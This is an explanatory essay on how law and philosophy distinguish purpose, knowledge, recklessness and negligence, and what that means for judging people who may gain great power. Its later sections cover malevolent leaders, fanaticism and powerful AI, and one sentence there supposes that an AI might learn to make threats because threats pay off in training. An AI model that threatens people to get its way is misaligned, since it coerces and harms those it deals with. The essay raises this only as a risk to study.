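# Good intentions, malice and recklessness in people who may gain great power

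## What intent, malice and recklessness mean

Rulers, founders of movements, major donors and heads of companies that build dangerous technologies often say they want to benefit other people, and many of them mean it. Philosophers, lawyers and political thinkers disagree about how much that should reassure everyone else. Some think the wish to do good is the best available sign that a person's success will do good. Others are more afraid of a sincere person who takes huge risks than of a malicious one, and still others think limits on power matter more than the character of whoever holds it.

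Everyday words such as "intent" and "malice" each cover several things, so the disagreement is hard to follow without definitions. Altruistic intent is a sincere aim of benefiting others, whether or not the action does so. Malice is the aim of harming others, either as an end or as a chosen means to something else. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm, without aiming to cause it. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk when they should have. The definitions of recklessness and negligence come from American criminal law, which distinguishes these states of mind in some detail.

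### One release, four states of mind

Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that could raise harvests across a continent. The company has barely tested the microbe, which spreads on its own and can't be recalled after release. Imagine four possible chief executives, each of whom would release it. Anna wants it to ruin a neighbouring country's crops. Ben wants the sales. He is practically certain that the microbe will wipe out smallholders' crops in one province, though he would rather it didn't. Carla knows that her own biologists put the chance of a regional crop failure at one in twenty, but she goes ahead because she expects better harvests to feed millions. David never asks what the microbe does outside the test plots, though any competent executive would have. If the same crops fail in all four cases, the act and the damage are identical and only the executive's state of mind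 differs.

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted and US states have adapted in different ways. Section 2.02 names the mental state in each of the four cases. Anna acts *purposely* because the harm is her "conscious object". Ben acts *knowingly* because he is aware that the harm is practically certain to follow. Carla acts *recklessly* if the risk she disregards is substantial and unjustifiable. David acts *negligently* because he should have been aware of the risk but was not.

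The four levels are ranked, and proof of a higher one always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who shows that Anna wanted the harm need not also show that she disregarded a risk of it. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981), an article in the American Journal of Criminal Law, therefore describes recklessness as the most critical of the four levels, since it makes the difference between conviction and acquittal for many crimes.

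The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. It also covers conditional purposes. If Anna planned to release the microbe only if the neighbouring government refused her demands, she would still have the purpose of ruining its crops.

There is little difference between purpose and knowledge in practice. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices in the US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), noted that the court had previously called the distinction "limited". She illustrated it with two drivers. One steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The other, driving a getaway car, would prefer a clear road but sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps going. Kagan's point was that each driver drove at someone he knew was there.

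In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe examined the distinction between intending harm and knowing that it will result. She described a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the inhabitants, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that this reply is not one of the answers to "Why?" that mark an action as intentional, and then asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. Under the Code, the man would have acted at least knowingly, despite his indifference.

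Practical certainty is still a demanding standard. If Ben had put the chance of ruin at 80 per cent, he would have acted recklessly rather than knowingly. The drafters set a lower standard for facts that already exist. A person counts as knowing such a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. So an executive who strongly suspects that a batch is contaminated, and deliberately avoids the test that would confirm it, can count as knowing that it is contaminated.

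In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats, the US Supreme Court (2023) said that recklessness is further from knowledge than knowledge is from purpose. Someone who acts knowingly is aware that harm is coming, whereas a reckless person has too little concern about a risk. The justices still considered recklessness blameworthy because they saw a reckless person as having deliberately decided to endanger someone. They treated negligence as a different kind of standard because courts measure it by what a reasonable person would have noticed, and the defendant's actual thoughts hardly matter.

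### When running a risk is reckless

Plenty of dangerous choices are not reckless. Carla's is reckless only if it meets four conditions.

To be reckless, she has to be aware of the risk, and she is, because she has read the memo. But suppose she had read it, worried for a week, and then persuaded herself that the biologists were exaggerating and the danger was negligible. On a strict reading she would then be negligent rather than reckless, because at the moment of release she no longer believed she was running a serious risk, even though the danger to the region's farmers would be the same.

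The risk also has to be substantial, but the drafters didn't define that with a number. Kagan wrote in *Borden* that a reckless risk can fall far short of a likelihood, and gave the example of a motorist who speeds through a crowded area with much less than an even chance of hitting anyone. Whether a probability is substantial seems to depend on what might happen. One in twenty could easily be enough when a region's food is at stake.

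The risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient may knowingly take a risk far greater than one in twenty, but this would not normally be called reckless, because the patient's alternative is worse. The good a person hopes to do matters here because, under section 2.02, a court considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. Feeding millions counts in Carla's favour, whereas winning a publicity race would not. It would still be natural to weigh that benefit against the size of the risk, and to ask whether two more years of field trials would have delivered most of the benefit with much less risk.

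Finally, disregarding the risk has to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, so small lapses do not count. This standard is also external. A court applies it to the facts as Carla knew them, but her own confidence that the gamble was worthwhile does not decide whether she was reckless.

The definition of negligence describes the risk and the gross deviation in nearly the same words as the definition of recklessness. Carla and David may take the same risk with equally little justification, but only Carla is aware of it.

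According to *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, some critics find the definition too abstract and complex for a jury, while others think it is not complex enough. Unprecedented technologies add another difficulty, because the test relies on a shared idea of what a law-abiding person would do in the situation. There may be no such idea about releasing a kind of microbe that nobody has released before.

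### Motive, intention, belief and competence

Each of the four levels describes a person's attitude to the harm, not their motive for acting. An intention covers what someone means to bring about, including the steps along the way, while a motive is their ultimate reason for doing it. Segev (2025), in *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law*, contrasts immediate and final goals: two people may both intend to take someone else's property, one to relieve poverty and the other out of greed.

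John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction, between motive and intention, in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*. A critic, the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, had imagined a tyrant who saves an enemy from drowning so that he can torture him later, and concluded that the rightness of a rescue depends on its motive. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant's act differs from a benevolent rescuer's because pulling the man out is only the first step of a far more atrocious act. For Mill, the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it, and it affects the act's morality only if it changes the act.

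Legal scholars disagree about what a motive is. Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, describes two camps. One holds that a motive is an emotion or character trait that causes an intention, as when someone kills out of compassion. The other holds that it is a further intention, as when someone enters a building in order to steal. Güver thinks the split is unnecessary, because any emotion that can serve as a motive includes a desire. Killing out of compassion, for example, is killing from a desire to end suffering. He also rejects the popular view that motives are always *ultimate* desires, and instead identifies a motive as the desire whose satisfaction would complete the action. That criticism may well be right about the concept, but people who call a leader well-intentioned are usually thinking of the leader's ultimate reasons, so that sense is more useful for judging the powerful.

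An English murder case shows how different motive and intention can be. Frances Inglis injected her brain-damaged son Tom, who was 22, with a lethal dose of heroin. She intended his death, and her motive was to end what she saw as a living hell. She told the court she had no malice, only love in her heart, as The Independent reported in *Mother's case highlights 'mercy killing' issues*. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction. Lord Judge, the Lord Chief Justice, ruled that the law of murder does not distinguish malevolent killings from those a relative commits out of love, although a sincere belief in acting mercifully can mitigate the sentence. In *Motive, Intention, and Morality in the Criminal Law*, Kaufman (2003) defends the orthodox rule, which extends well beyond murder, that motive is irrelevant to criminal liability. He allows exceptions for crimes defined partly by motive, such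 as hate crimes, and for defences that depend on motive, such as duress.

Güver adds that the initial prognosis for Inglis's son had been positive. Her compassion could be sincere even if she was wrong about his suffering or his prospects. A person's motive and intention are therefore separate from the accuracy of their beliefs, and a kind motive does not by itself make those beliefs more accurate.

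Competence, the ability to bring about what one intends, is separate from intent, malice and recklessness. Anna might be malicious but do no harm because her microbe dies in the first frost. Carla might be so good at distribution that her product reaches every field on the continent within a season, which would make the crop failure larger if she is wrong about the microbe.

It follows that an altruistic motive can sit at any level of the Code. Carla already has one. Ben could accept the ruin of one province's smallholders as the price of feeding everybody else. David could be so absorbed in the good the microbe will do that he never thinks to ask about the harm. And Anna could want a famine next door because she believes that it will bring down a government whose wars would kill far more people. Her aim is still harm, as a chosen means, so this is still malice as defined above, even though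 she hates nobody. (In ideological fanaticism, moral certainty and a readiness to use any means come together with hatred of an out-group.)

Segev discusses a smaller version of Anna's reasoning. A person intends to harm someone innocent solely because she believes it is the only way to prevent much more serious harm to someone else. She counts the lesser harm as a reason against acting, but thinks it would be morally worse to let the greater harm happen. Segev thinks she is not culpable, even if she has a relevant fact wrong. Others dispute this, just as they dispute whether the law's ranking of the four levels is morally right.

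### Blame and prediction

If Segev is right, and the reasoning that excuses his imagined agent would also excuse an altruistic Anna, then she would deserve little or no blame for the famine, but her neighbours would still starve. How much blame a powerful person would deserve is a separate question from what is likely to happen if they succeed.

Blame depends on what a person wanted, what they knew, and what they ought to have noticed. The danger they pose depends on those things too, but also on whether their beliefs are accurate, how capable they are, and who is in a position to stop them. The person who deserves more blame is therefore not always the more dangerous one. If Anna's microbes always die in the frost, she deserves a great deal of blame but poses little danger. If Carla has talked herself out of her worries, she may deserve less blame than if she still had them, but she is at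 least as dangerous, and quite possibly more so, because someone who still sees a risk might try the microbe on an island first.

The main question about people who may gain great power is how they would use it. Voters, investors, colleagues and officials have to decide whether to support or restrain such a person before anyone knows the results, and a sound verdict on their guilt would come too late to help the victims.

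Motive is still useful evidence to a forecaster. Mill denied that motive affects the morality of an act, but added that it makes a great difference to how we should judge the agent, especially when it reveals "a bent of character" that makes useful or hurtful actions likely. He did not say in that footnote how strong the evidence is, and a forecast depends a good deal on its strength.

American judges have faced a predictive question of this kind. The statute at issue in *Borden* sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal possession of a gun by anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. According to Kagan, Congress was worried about people who might deliberately shoot somebody if they had a gun. One of Charles Borden's earlier convictions was for *reckless* aggravated assault, and the justices decided by five votes to four that a reckless offence does not count as a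 violent felony. Kagan's opinion rests mainly on the statute's wording, which she read as requiring force aimed at a target, but she also argued that reckless offenders, such as dangerous drivers, are very different from the people Congress had in mind.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. In a passage that The ALI Adviser quotes, he argued that the statute easily covers someone who commits three reckless assaults or homicides and then unlawfully possesses firearms. Whether or not he read the statute correctly, his argument is persuasive as a forecast, because a person who has committed three reckless homicides is dangerous with a gun whatever his intentions. Kavanaugh's offender has a record of similar acts, but people about to gain great power have usually never held nearly as much before. Anyone predicting their conduct therefore has to rely on what they did when the stakes were lower and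 on what they say they want.

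## Whether malice is morally worse than recklessness

Most people would say that Anna, who wants her neighbours' crops to fail, is worse than Carla, who hopes they won't. The reason is harder to explain if both release the same microbe and the same fields die. Some philosophers think that aiming at harm makes the act itself harder to justify. Others think the aim matters only to how we judge the person, and still others treat malice and recklessness as different degrees of the same fault.

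### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The best-known attempt to explain why aiming at harm is worse is the doctrine of double effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker provided that he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

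- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not her means of producing the good one.
- She has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that his bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the tactical raid can be permissible and the terror raid cannot, because only the terror bomber needs the deaths to achieve his aim.

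The tactical bomber still has obligations to the civilians. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small. A harm also doesn't become acceptable just because nobody intended it. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he foresaw the death but didn't intend it.

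If Carla's gamble is reckless, and so unjustifiable, she has no proportionate reason for it and fails the last condition. Anna fails the conditions about intention and means. Both releases are therefore wrong, but the four conditions don't rank wrong acts by how wrong they are. Warren Quinn's version comes closer to a ranking because he dropped the absolute ban on harmful means and instead required a larger benefit to offset them. Under his version, Anna would need a better justification than Carla for the same damage.

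Another argument that malice is worse is that someone who intends harm will adjust the rest of their conduct to bring it about. Antill (2022), in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, gives a version of this argument, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one will be relieved if that person gets clear, but a bystander who plans to stop the trolley by pushing somebody in front of it has to prevent that person from escaping. Likewise, Carla would be delighted to learn that her microbe had mutated into something harmless, whereas Anna would go back to the laboratory to try again.

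Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), explained why aiming at harm might be bad in itself, apart from making harm more likely. In his example, a man whose friends are badly injured in a crash needs a car, and the frightened woman who owns one has locked herself in the bathroom. He could twist her grandchild's arm until she hands over the keys. If the child doesn't cry loudly enough, he will have to twist harder. Nagel argued that someone who aims at an evil lets it guide him, when it ought to repel him.

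Antill has a good reply, which compares two people with the same goal. One can reach it only by pushing a victim onto the tracks, and hates the idea. The other can reach it by driving through someone who is in the way, and doesn't care. If a slower route opens up that hurts nobody, the reluctant killer takes it, but the indifferent one sees no reason to. Similarly, if Anna wanted a famine only to bring down a murderous government, she might readily welcome a peaceful alternative.

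The line between means and side effects is also hard to draw. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber doesn't strictly need civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war ends. Anna could likewise say that she wanted the harvests lost and that the hunger was a by-product. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Quinn asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his own purpose, even if the harm itself isn't useful to him. The terror bomber fails this test, but he fails it because he uses people, which someone can do without malice.

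### Whether intention affects what a person may do

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine of double effect confuses whether an act is permissible with what we should think of the person who does it. She held that intention bears only on the second question. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop bombs that will destroy a munitions factory and also kill children. According to double effect, the answer depends on which of the two results he intends. Thomson found this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the factory, the children and the war, and he won't learn anything about them by examining his own mind.

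T. M. Scanlon developed the idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided. He argued that deadly force in war is permissible only if its expected military advantage, such as destroying munitions, is large enough to justify the harm to civilians. A terror raid has no such justification, whatever the pilot is thinking. Scanlon allowed exceptions. For example, a friendly visit can be wrong because the friendliness is fake.

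If they are right, Anna's release and Carla's are wrong for the same reason. An organism that nobody can recall endangers farmers, and the expected benefit doesn't justify the danger. Anna deserves harsher blame, but a regulator could decide whether to allow the release without knowing either executive's motives.

Defenders of double effect can reply that people choose plans rather than single movements. A plan to kill civilians includes attacking again if they survive, and a person can sensibly ask whether she may adopt such a plan. This reply seems right for a long campaign but is less convincing for a single irreversible release, after which neither woman has anything left to do.

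### A single scale of concern

Peter Strawson pointed out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that an injury may hurt just as much whether someone inflicts it out of malice, out of contempt or by accident. We resent the other person's attitude towards us. Antill groups Strawson's successors under the label "reasons-responsiveness". On their accounts, a wrongdoer is culpable to the extent that he failed to give other people's interests their proper weight.

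Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan used a similar idea to rebuild the legal categories. In *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), they start from recklessness and treat purpose and knowledge as forms of it, since all three show insufficient concern for others. They also deny that a risk must be "substantial" as well as "unjustifiable" to be reckless. Even a tiny risk can be reckless if the reason for taking it is bad enough, so a malicious attempt still counts when it is very unlikely to succeed. They judge the person by the risk she believed she was taking.

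Antill uses simple arithmetic to compare speeding drivers. Let *p* be the probability of harm as the driver sees it, *b* the value she puts on her goal, and *w* the weight she gives to the harm. If she reasons consistently, she goes ahead only when *p* × *w* is less than *b*, so *w* must be less than *b*/*p*. Suppose one driver is certain that she is breaking the speed limit, and her reason for hurrying is worth 2 units to her. Another thinks there is an even chance that he is breaking it, and his reason is worth 1 unit to him. In both cases, *w* must be less than 2. The law would call the first driver knowing and the second reckless, though their choices are consistent with the same concern for other people.

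A reckless act can even look worse than a knowing one. Antill describes a landlord who knows there is a 5 per cent chance that his outdated fire alarms will lead to at least one tenant's death, but won't pay to upgrade them. If the upgrade costs $10,000, his choice implies that he values a tenant's life at less than $200,000. By contrast, a mother might open a sluice to save her child from drowning, knowing that the water will drown a neighbour. Even if she acts wrongly, her choice implies only that she values the neighbour's life less than her own child's. The landlord seems worse, although he is only reckless and she kills knowingly.

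Alexander and Ferzan's scale gives this result directly. Thomson and Scanlon can reach it too, as a judgement about the landlord rather than about which acts are permissible. Double effect helps less, because neither person intends a death. Only its condition about proportionate reasons separates them, and that condition doesn't concern whether someone aims at harm. This doesn't refute the doctrine, since it compares means with side effects when everything else is equal, but a difference in reasons can clearly outweigh a difference in state of mind.

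Antill thinks this happens regularly in homicide. He cites research in which between 75 and 93 per cent of women who had killed, particularly those who had killed a partner, reported that the victim had assaulted or abused them. He contrasts them with a nightclub owner who never checked his emergency exits, and whose patrons died in a fire. The contrast is persuasive, but Antill chose sympathetic killers, and a sample of contract killings would point the other way. The *Model Penal Code* makes an exception to its ranking by treating a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, sees this exception as a sign of a real difficulty with the ranking.

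The single scale also has a gap, because *b*/*p* is only the most that someone could value the lives he endangers. The landlord might value his tenants' lives at $199,000 or at nothing. A sadist would be below zero, because he counts the harm as a reason to act. So malice does seem worse in kind when someone wants harm for its own sake. Harm chosen as a means is different, because the Anna who hopes to prevent a war might give her victims' lives a great deal of weight.

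### Utilitarians on motive

Jeremy Bentham denied that any motive is bad in itself. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he described malice as pleasure in somebody else's pain, and held that even this pleasure is good in itself, though its consequences make it bad. In one of his examples, a boy reads an improving book, spins a top, or lets a mad ox loose in a crowd. His motive may be curiosity each time, but people call it abominable only in the case of the ox. Bentham also called a result "obliquely intentional" if the person foresaw it as likely without wanting it. Ben, who expects to ruin one province and would rather not, therefore intends the ruin obliquely.

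On Mill's distinction between motive and intention, Carla's wish to feed millions counts towards her worth as an agent but doesn't make the release morally better. Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning man does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. He could still distinguish Anna's act from Carla's, because the two women intend different things. A utilitarian who looked only at expected results couldn't distinguish the acts if those results were the same.

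Robert Adams asked which motives it is most useful for people to have. In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976) he described Jack, an art lover who stays far too long at the cathedral at Chartres, misses dinner and has to drive at night. Someone who strictly calculated benefits would have left earlier but enjoyed the cathedral less, so Jack is better off with the motive that made him stay. A good motive can therefore lead to a wrong act. An inventor's boldness might be like this, if it produces many useful things and one bad release. Jack's mistake had minor consequences, but whether such boldness is worth having depends on how bad the release is.

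### The gambler who wins

In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Nagel described a man who drives drunk and swerves onto the pavement. If nobody is there, he has committed a fairly minor offence. If there are pedestrians in the way, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably face a charge of manslaughter. He was equally reckless in both cases. Most people believe that we are to blame only for what we control, but also that the driver who kills is more to blame. Nagel saw a conflict between these beliefs and did not think he could resolve it.

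Thomas Nagel found the problem of moral luck in politics too. If the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and worse repression, he wrote, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. Michael Zimmerman proposed a solution in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002). He argued that a reckless driver who kills someone is responsible for more things than an equally reckless driver who happens to hit no one, because he is also responsible for the death, but he is not responsible to a greater degree.

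With a one in twenty chance of the fields dying, Carla would most likely get a good harvest and a reputation for courage. But if the risk was unjustifiable when she took it, a good harvest wouldn't make it justifiable. Zimmerman would consider her exactly as culpable as if the fields had died. Someone who accepts moral luck can say that she is less to blame because they survived, but not that she decided well.

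Her success would also be poor evidence that she had been careful. A perfectly safe release always avoids disaster and Carla's avoids it nineteen times in twenty, so a good harvest is only about 1.05 times as likely after a safe release as after hers. People who judge her by the harvest alone could hardly tell whether she had been careful or reckless.

### How ordinary people rank states of mind

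Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether Americans judge states of mind as the Code's drafters assumed. They wrote thirty short stories in which a man called John causes harm, for example by leaving planks on a trail where two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. They recruited 1,326 people from 47 states for several online experiments. In the main experiments, nobody saw two versions of the same story, because that would have made the purpose of the comparison obvious.

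In the first experiment, 196 participants read the stories without any legal definitions and rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm least, whether the harm was trivial or fatal. But the ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six, participants punished John more when he was reckless. Keeping the definitions on screen for other participants made little difference.

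Another 201 people matched each story to a definition. They correctly classified 78 per cent of the purposeful versions and 88 per cent of the blameless ones, but only 50 per cent of the knowing, 40 per cent of the reckless and 48 per cent of the negligent. Guessing would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. Nine professors of criminal law got 84 per cent right overall. The difference between knowing and reckless matters greatly to defendants. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison, and a reckless one carried two to six years, with probation possible.

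The experiments are weaker evidence about gambles like Carla's. In some reckless versions, John thought the harm was "very likely" or that there was a good chance of it, so participants were often comparing near certainty with high probability. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, many reckless versions also stressed that John chose to take the risk, which may have annoyed participants.

Antill adds that John's reasons changed along with his state of mind. The purposeful John wants revenge on noisy cyclists, while the knowing John wants to get on with his carpentry. Participants who judged the knowing John harshly may have understood his state of mind and thought his reason was weak. That could explain many of the punishment ratings, but it less easily explains the errors in the matching task, which didn't require participants to judge how bad John was.

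Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) found that lay people consider recklessness enough for punishment in cases where legislatures and courts tend to require that the person acted knowingly.

People's moral views also affect whether they see a harm as intended. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told passers-by in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Of those told that the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. Of those told that it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect, which needs a neutral way to tell intended harms from side effects. It is also a reason for caution when the public accuses a powerful person of intending harm.

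### Blame and the size of a risk

Shen and colleagues suggest another reason people punish recklessness so heavily. Participants may have imagined having John in their own community, where a reckless man may be more frightening. That is a judgement about danger, which a moral ranking can't settle. Philosophers compare malice with recklessness fairly by keeping the harm, its probability and the possible benefit the same and changing only the agent's attitude, but people who seek power differ in all four at once.

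How much concern for others a gamble shows depends on the ratio of lives risked to lives saved. Suppose one person takes a 5 per cent risk of killing one stranger in order to save ten, and another takes the same risk of killing a hundred million in order to save a billion. Their choices are consistent with the same concern for each potential victim, although the second gamble is a hundred million times larger. Neither person has to be malicious, or even especially callous, to take the risk.

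That calculation also uses the benefit the person believes in. Someone convinced that her project will save humanity can take an enormous risk and, by Alexander and Ferzan's subjective standard, still show plenty of concern for the people she endangers. If the real benefit is a thousandth of what she imagined, she may deserve little blame for the mistake, but those people face the same risk for far less benefit.

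## The view that good intent matters most

People who think good intent matters most predict that the values of whoever holds great power will largely decide how things turn out, and increasingly so as technology improves. They see malice in the powerful as the worst case and benevolence as the best protection. Their prediction doesn't depend on whether Anna deserves more blame than Carla.

### From wishes to outcomes

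For most of history, what happened to people depended only loosely on what their rulers wanted. Plague could kill half a city under a well-meaning king, and a cruel king could do little to villages a month's ride away.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay, explains why this might change. Its authors note that deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because technology has given people more control. They accept that natural and accidental harms still dominate today. But if civilisation lasts long enough to invent superintelligent AI and similarly powerful tools, they expect outcomes to depend more on what powerful agents want and less on nature and mistakes. They also think such technology could let one person do damage that used to require control of a state.

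A weighted average makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *c* be the share of the outcome that a ruler controls, *V* the value of what she would choose, and *N* the value of what nature and accident would bring anyway. The outcome is then worth *cV* + (1 − *c*)*N*. Suppose a kind ruler's choices are worth 100 and a sadist's are worth −100. Replacing the kind ruler with the sadist lowers the value of the outcome by 20 points when *c* is 0.1 and by 180 points when *c* is 0.9, where nature and accident have only a tenth of the weight.

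The argument's weak point is its assumption that control grows with power. Carla can put her microbe in every field on a continent, but she can't control what it does there or remove it. A technology like hers makes accidents bigger. So the argument works best for a civilisation whose technology is already mature, and much less well while people are first building it.

### Leaders with malevolent traits

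If values decide outcomes, the people to worry about most are those with the worst values. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, described them using four personality traits. Machiavellian people habitually manipulate others for their own ends and are indifferent to morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Many people flatter their bosses, for example, though very few would kill an old friend to consolidate their power. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if at least some of the traits are very pronounced in them.

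Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After a group of men tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their executions filmed, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. All three leaders were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities in history, and Althaus and Baumann infer that leaders' malevolence is correlated with the harm done under their rule.

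Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the correlation between leaders' dark traits and atrocities has other possible explanations. Political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. They reply that some people gained power in fairly autocratic systems and used it relatively well, such as Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. This makes it plausible that personality matters when a ruler faces few constraints. But five hand-picked examples can't show how much it matters, and we may think of these men as benevolent partly because we approve of what they did.

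Althaus and Baumann expect some of the damage from malevolent leaders to be deliberate. A sadist with advanced technology could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. But they also expect such leaders to be reckless. Psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking, so a malevolent head of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. If that's right, keeping malicious people out of power would prevent some recklessness too.

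Common psychopathy scales, however, combine two groups of traits. The first includes cruelty, grandiosity and lack of guilt, and the second includes impulsiveness and poor planning. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, because they can control themselves well enough to avoid detection. Evidence about impulsive psychopaths may therefore be a poor guide to how patient ones treat risk. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers fairly weak, and are only somewhat confident in it.

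The worst scenario they describe is permanent. They ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with a superhuman AI that did what he wanted and the technology to live forever by copying his mind into a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain him. This would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived.

### Malice compared with irresponsibility

An irresponsible person with the same AI might also cause an existential catastrophe. People who hold this view therefore need reasons to worry more about a malicious person, and there are several.

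Suppose that Carla controlled a very powerful AI system. She would accept some risk of killing everybody if she thought the benefits were large enough, but she would see the deaths as bad and would give up something to avoid them. A malicious person has less reason to avoid the risk, and might try to increase it. The worst outcome Carla is likely to cause by accident is extinction. Somebody who wanted people to suffer could keep them alive to make them suffer, which may be worse than extinction. So even people who doubt that humanity's long-term survival would be good have a reason to keep malicious people out of power.

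Malicious values might also last longer. A thoughtful altruist would probably want an AI that people could still correct, because she might be wrong about what is good. If Carla accidentally built an AI with a pointless goal, she wouldn't have tried to make that goal permanent. But a malicious ruler would have strong reason to protect his aims from later interference.

It would matter who was giving an AI instructions even if the AI didn't follow them exactly. A small mistake in describing good values to the AI might lose most of what makes them good, but a slightly garbled version of a sadist's wishes could still be terrible.

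The historical evidence about entrenchment supports this argument less than it first appears to. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and raised monuments with names meaning that they would last forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. With better technology, he might have made the change permanent. But none of this requires malice. Akhenaten may well have believed he was giving Egypt the true god, and people who are certain they are right have a strong motive to stop later generations from undoing their work.

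There are also practical reasons not to concentrate on malice:

- Ordinary security and oversight would stop many malicious people anyway. A hacker with no cruel intentions might steal an AI system and sell it to someone who has them, and a company can prevent the theft without assessing anybody's character.
- Nobody has to be malicious for an AI to turn out vindictive. If making threats pays off in training, an AI might learn to make them even though its developers never wanted this.
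- Much of the danger comes from a few unlikely and extremely bad scenarios, so anybody who dislikes spending money on long shots will give it less weight.
- Publicising how much harm a malicious ruler could do might give somebody ideas.

The definition of malice can also shift during the argument. Spite, unforgiving pride and a refusal ever to back down might be as dangerous as psychopathy in a race to build powerful AI. But if malice includes all these traits, much of the evidence about psychopaths and sadists no longer applies.

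The comparison makes a good case that a malicious ruler would be worse than an irresponsible one with the same power. But expected harm also depends on how likely each is to gain that power, which the comparison doesn't show.

### What the atrocities since 1800 show

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on destructive beliefs rather than cruel personalities. It argues that ideological fanaticism, which combines certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means, was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Its examples include the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese holy war whose leader claimed to be a messiah, and the crimes of the Nazi, Stalinist and Maoist regimes.

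To make their list, they counted 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68 per cent. They don't count two of the ten as fanatical. They attribute King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed, and the First World War mainly to competition between states. For the other eight, they claim only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes.

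Some of the numbers depend on judgement calls, which the authors acknowledge. They counted the Second World War as three events, although it could have been one. For the Congo and two Chinese conflicts, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, they included deaths from disease and hunger because nineteenth-century records rarely separate them from killings. They also note that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. None of this seems to undermine the main result. In a separate count of the larger events, the authors attribute 69 per cent of deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones.

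The rule about intention matters much more. The authors included only intentional mass killing. The Ukrainian famine of the 1930s is on the list because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They excluded the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they judged that nobody had meant to starve those people. Together the excluded famines killed roughly a third as many people as the top ten. If the Indian famines were counted as one event, both they and the Chinese famine would have made the list.

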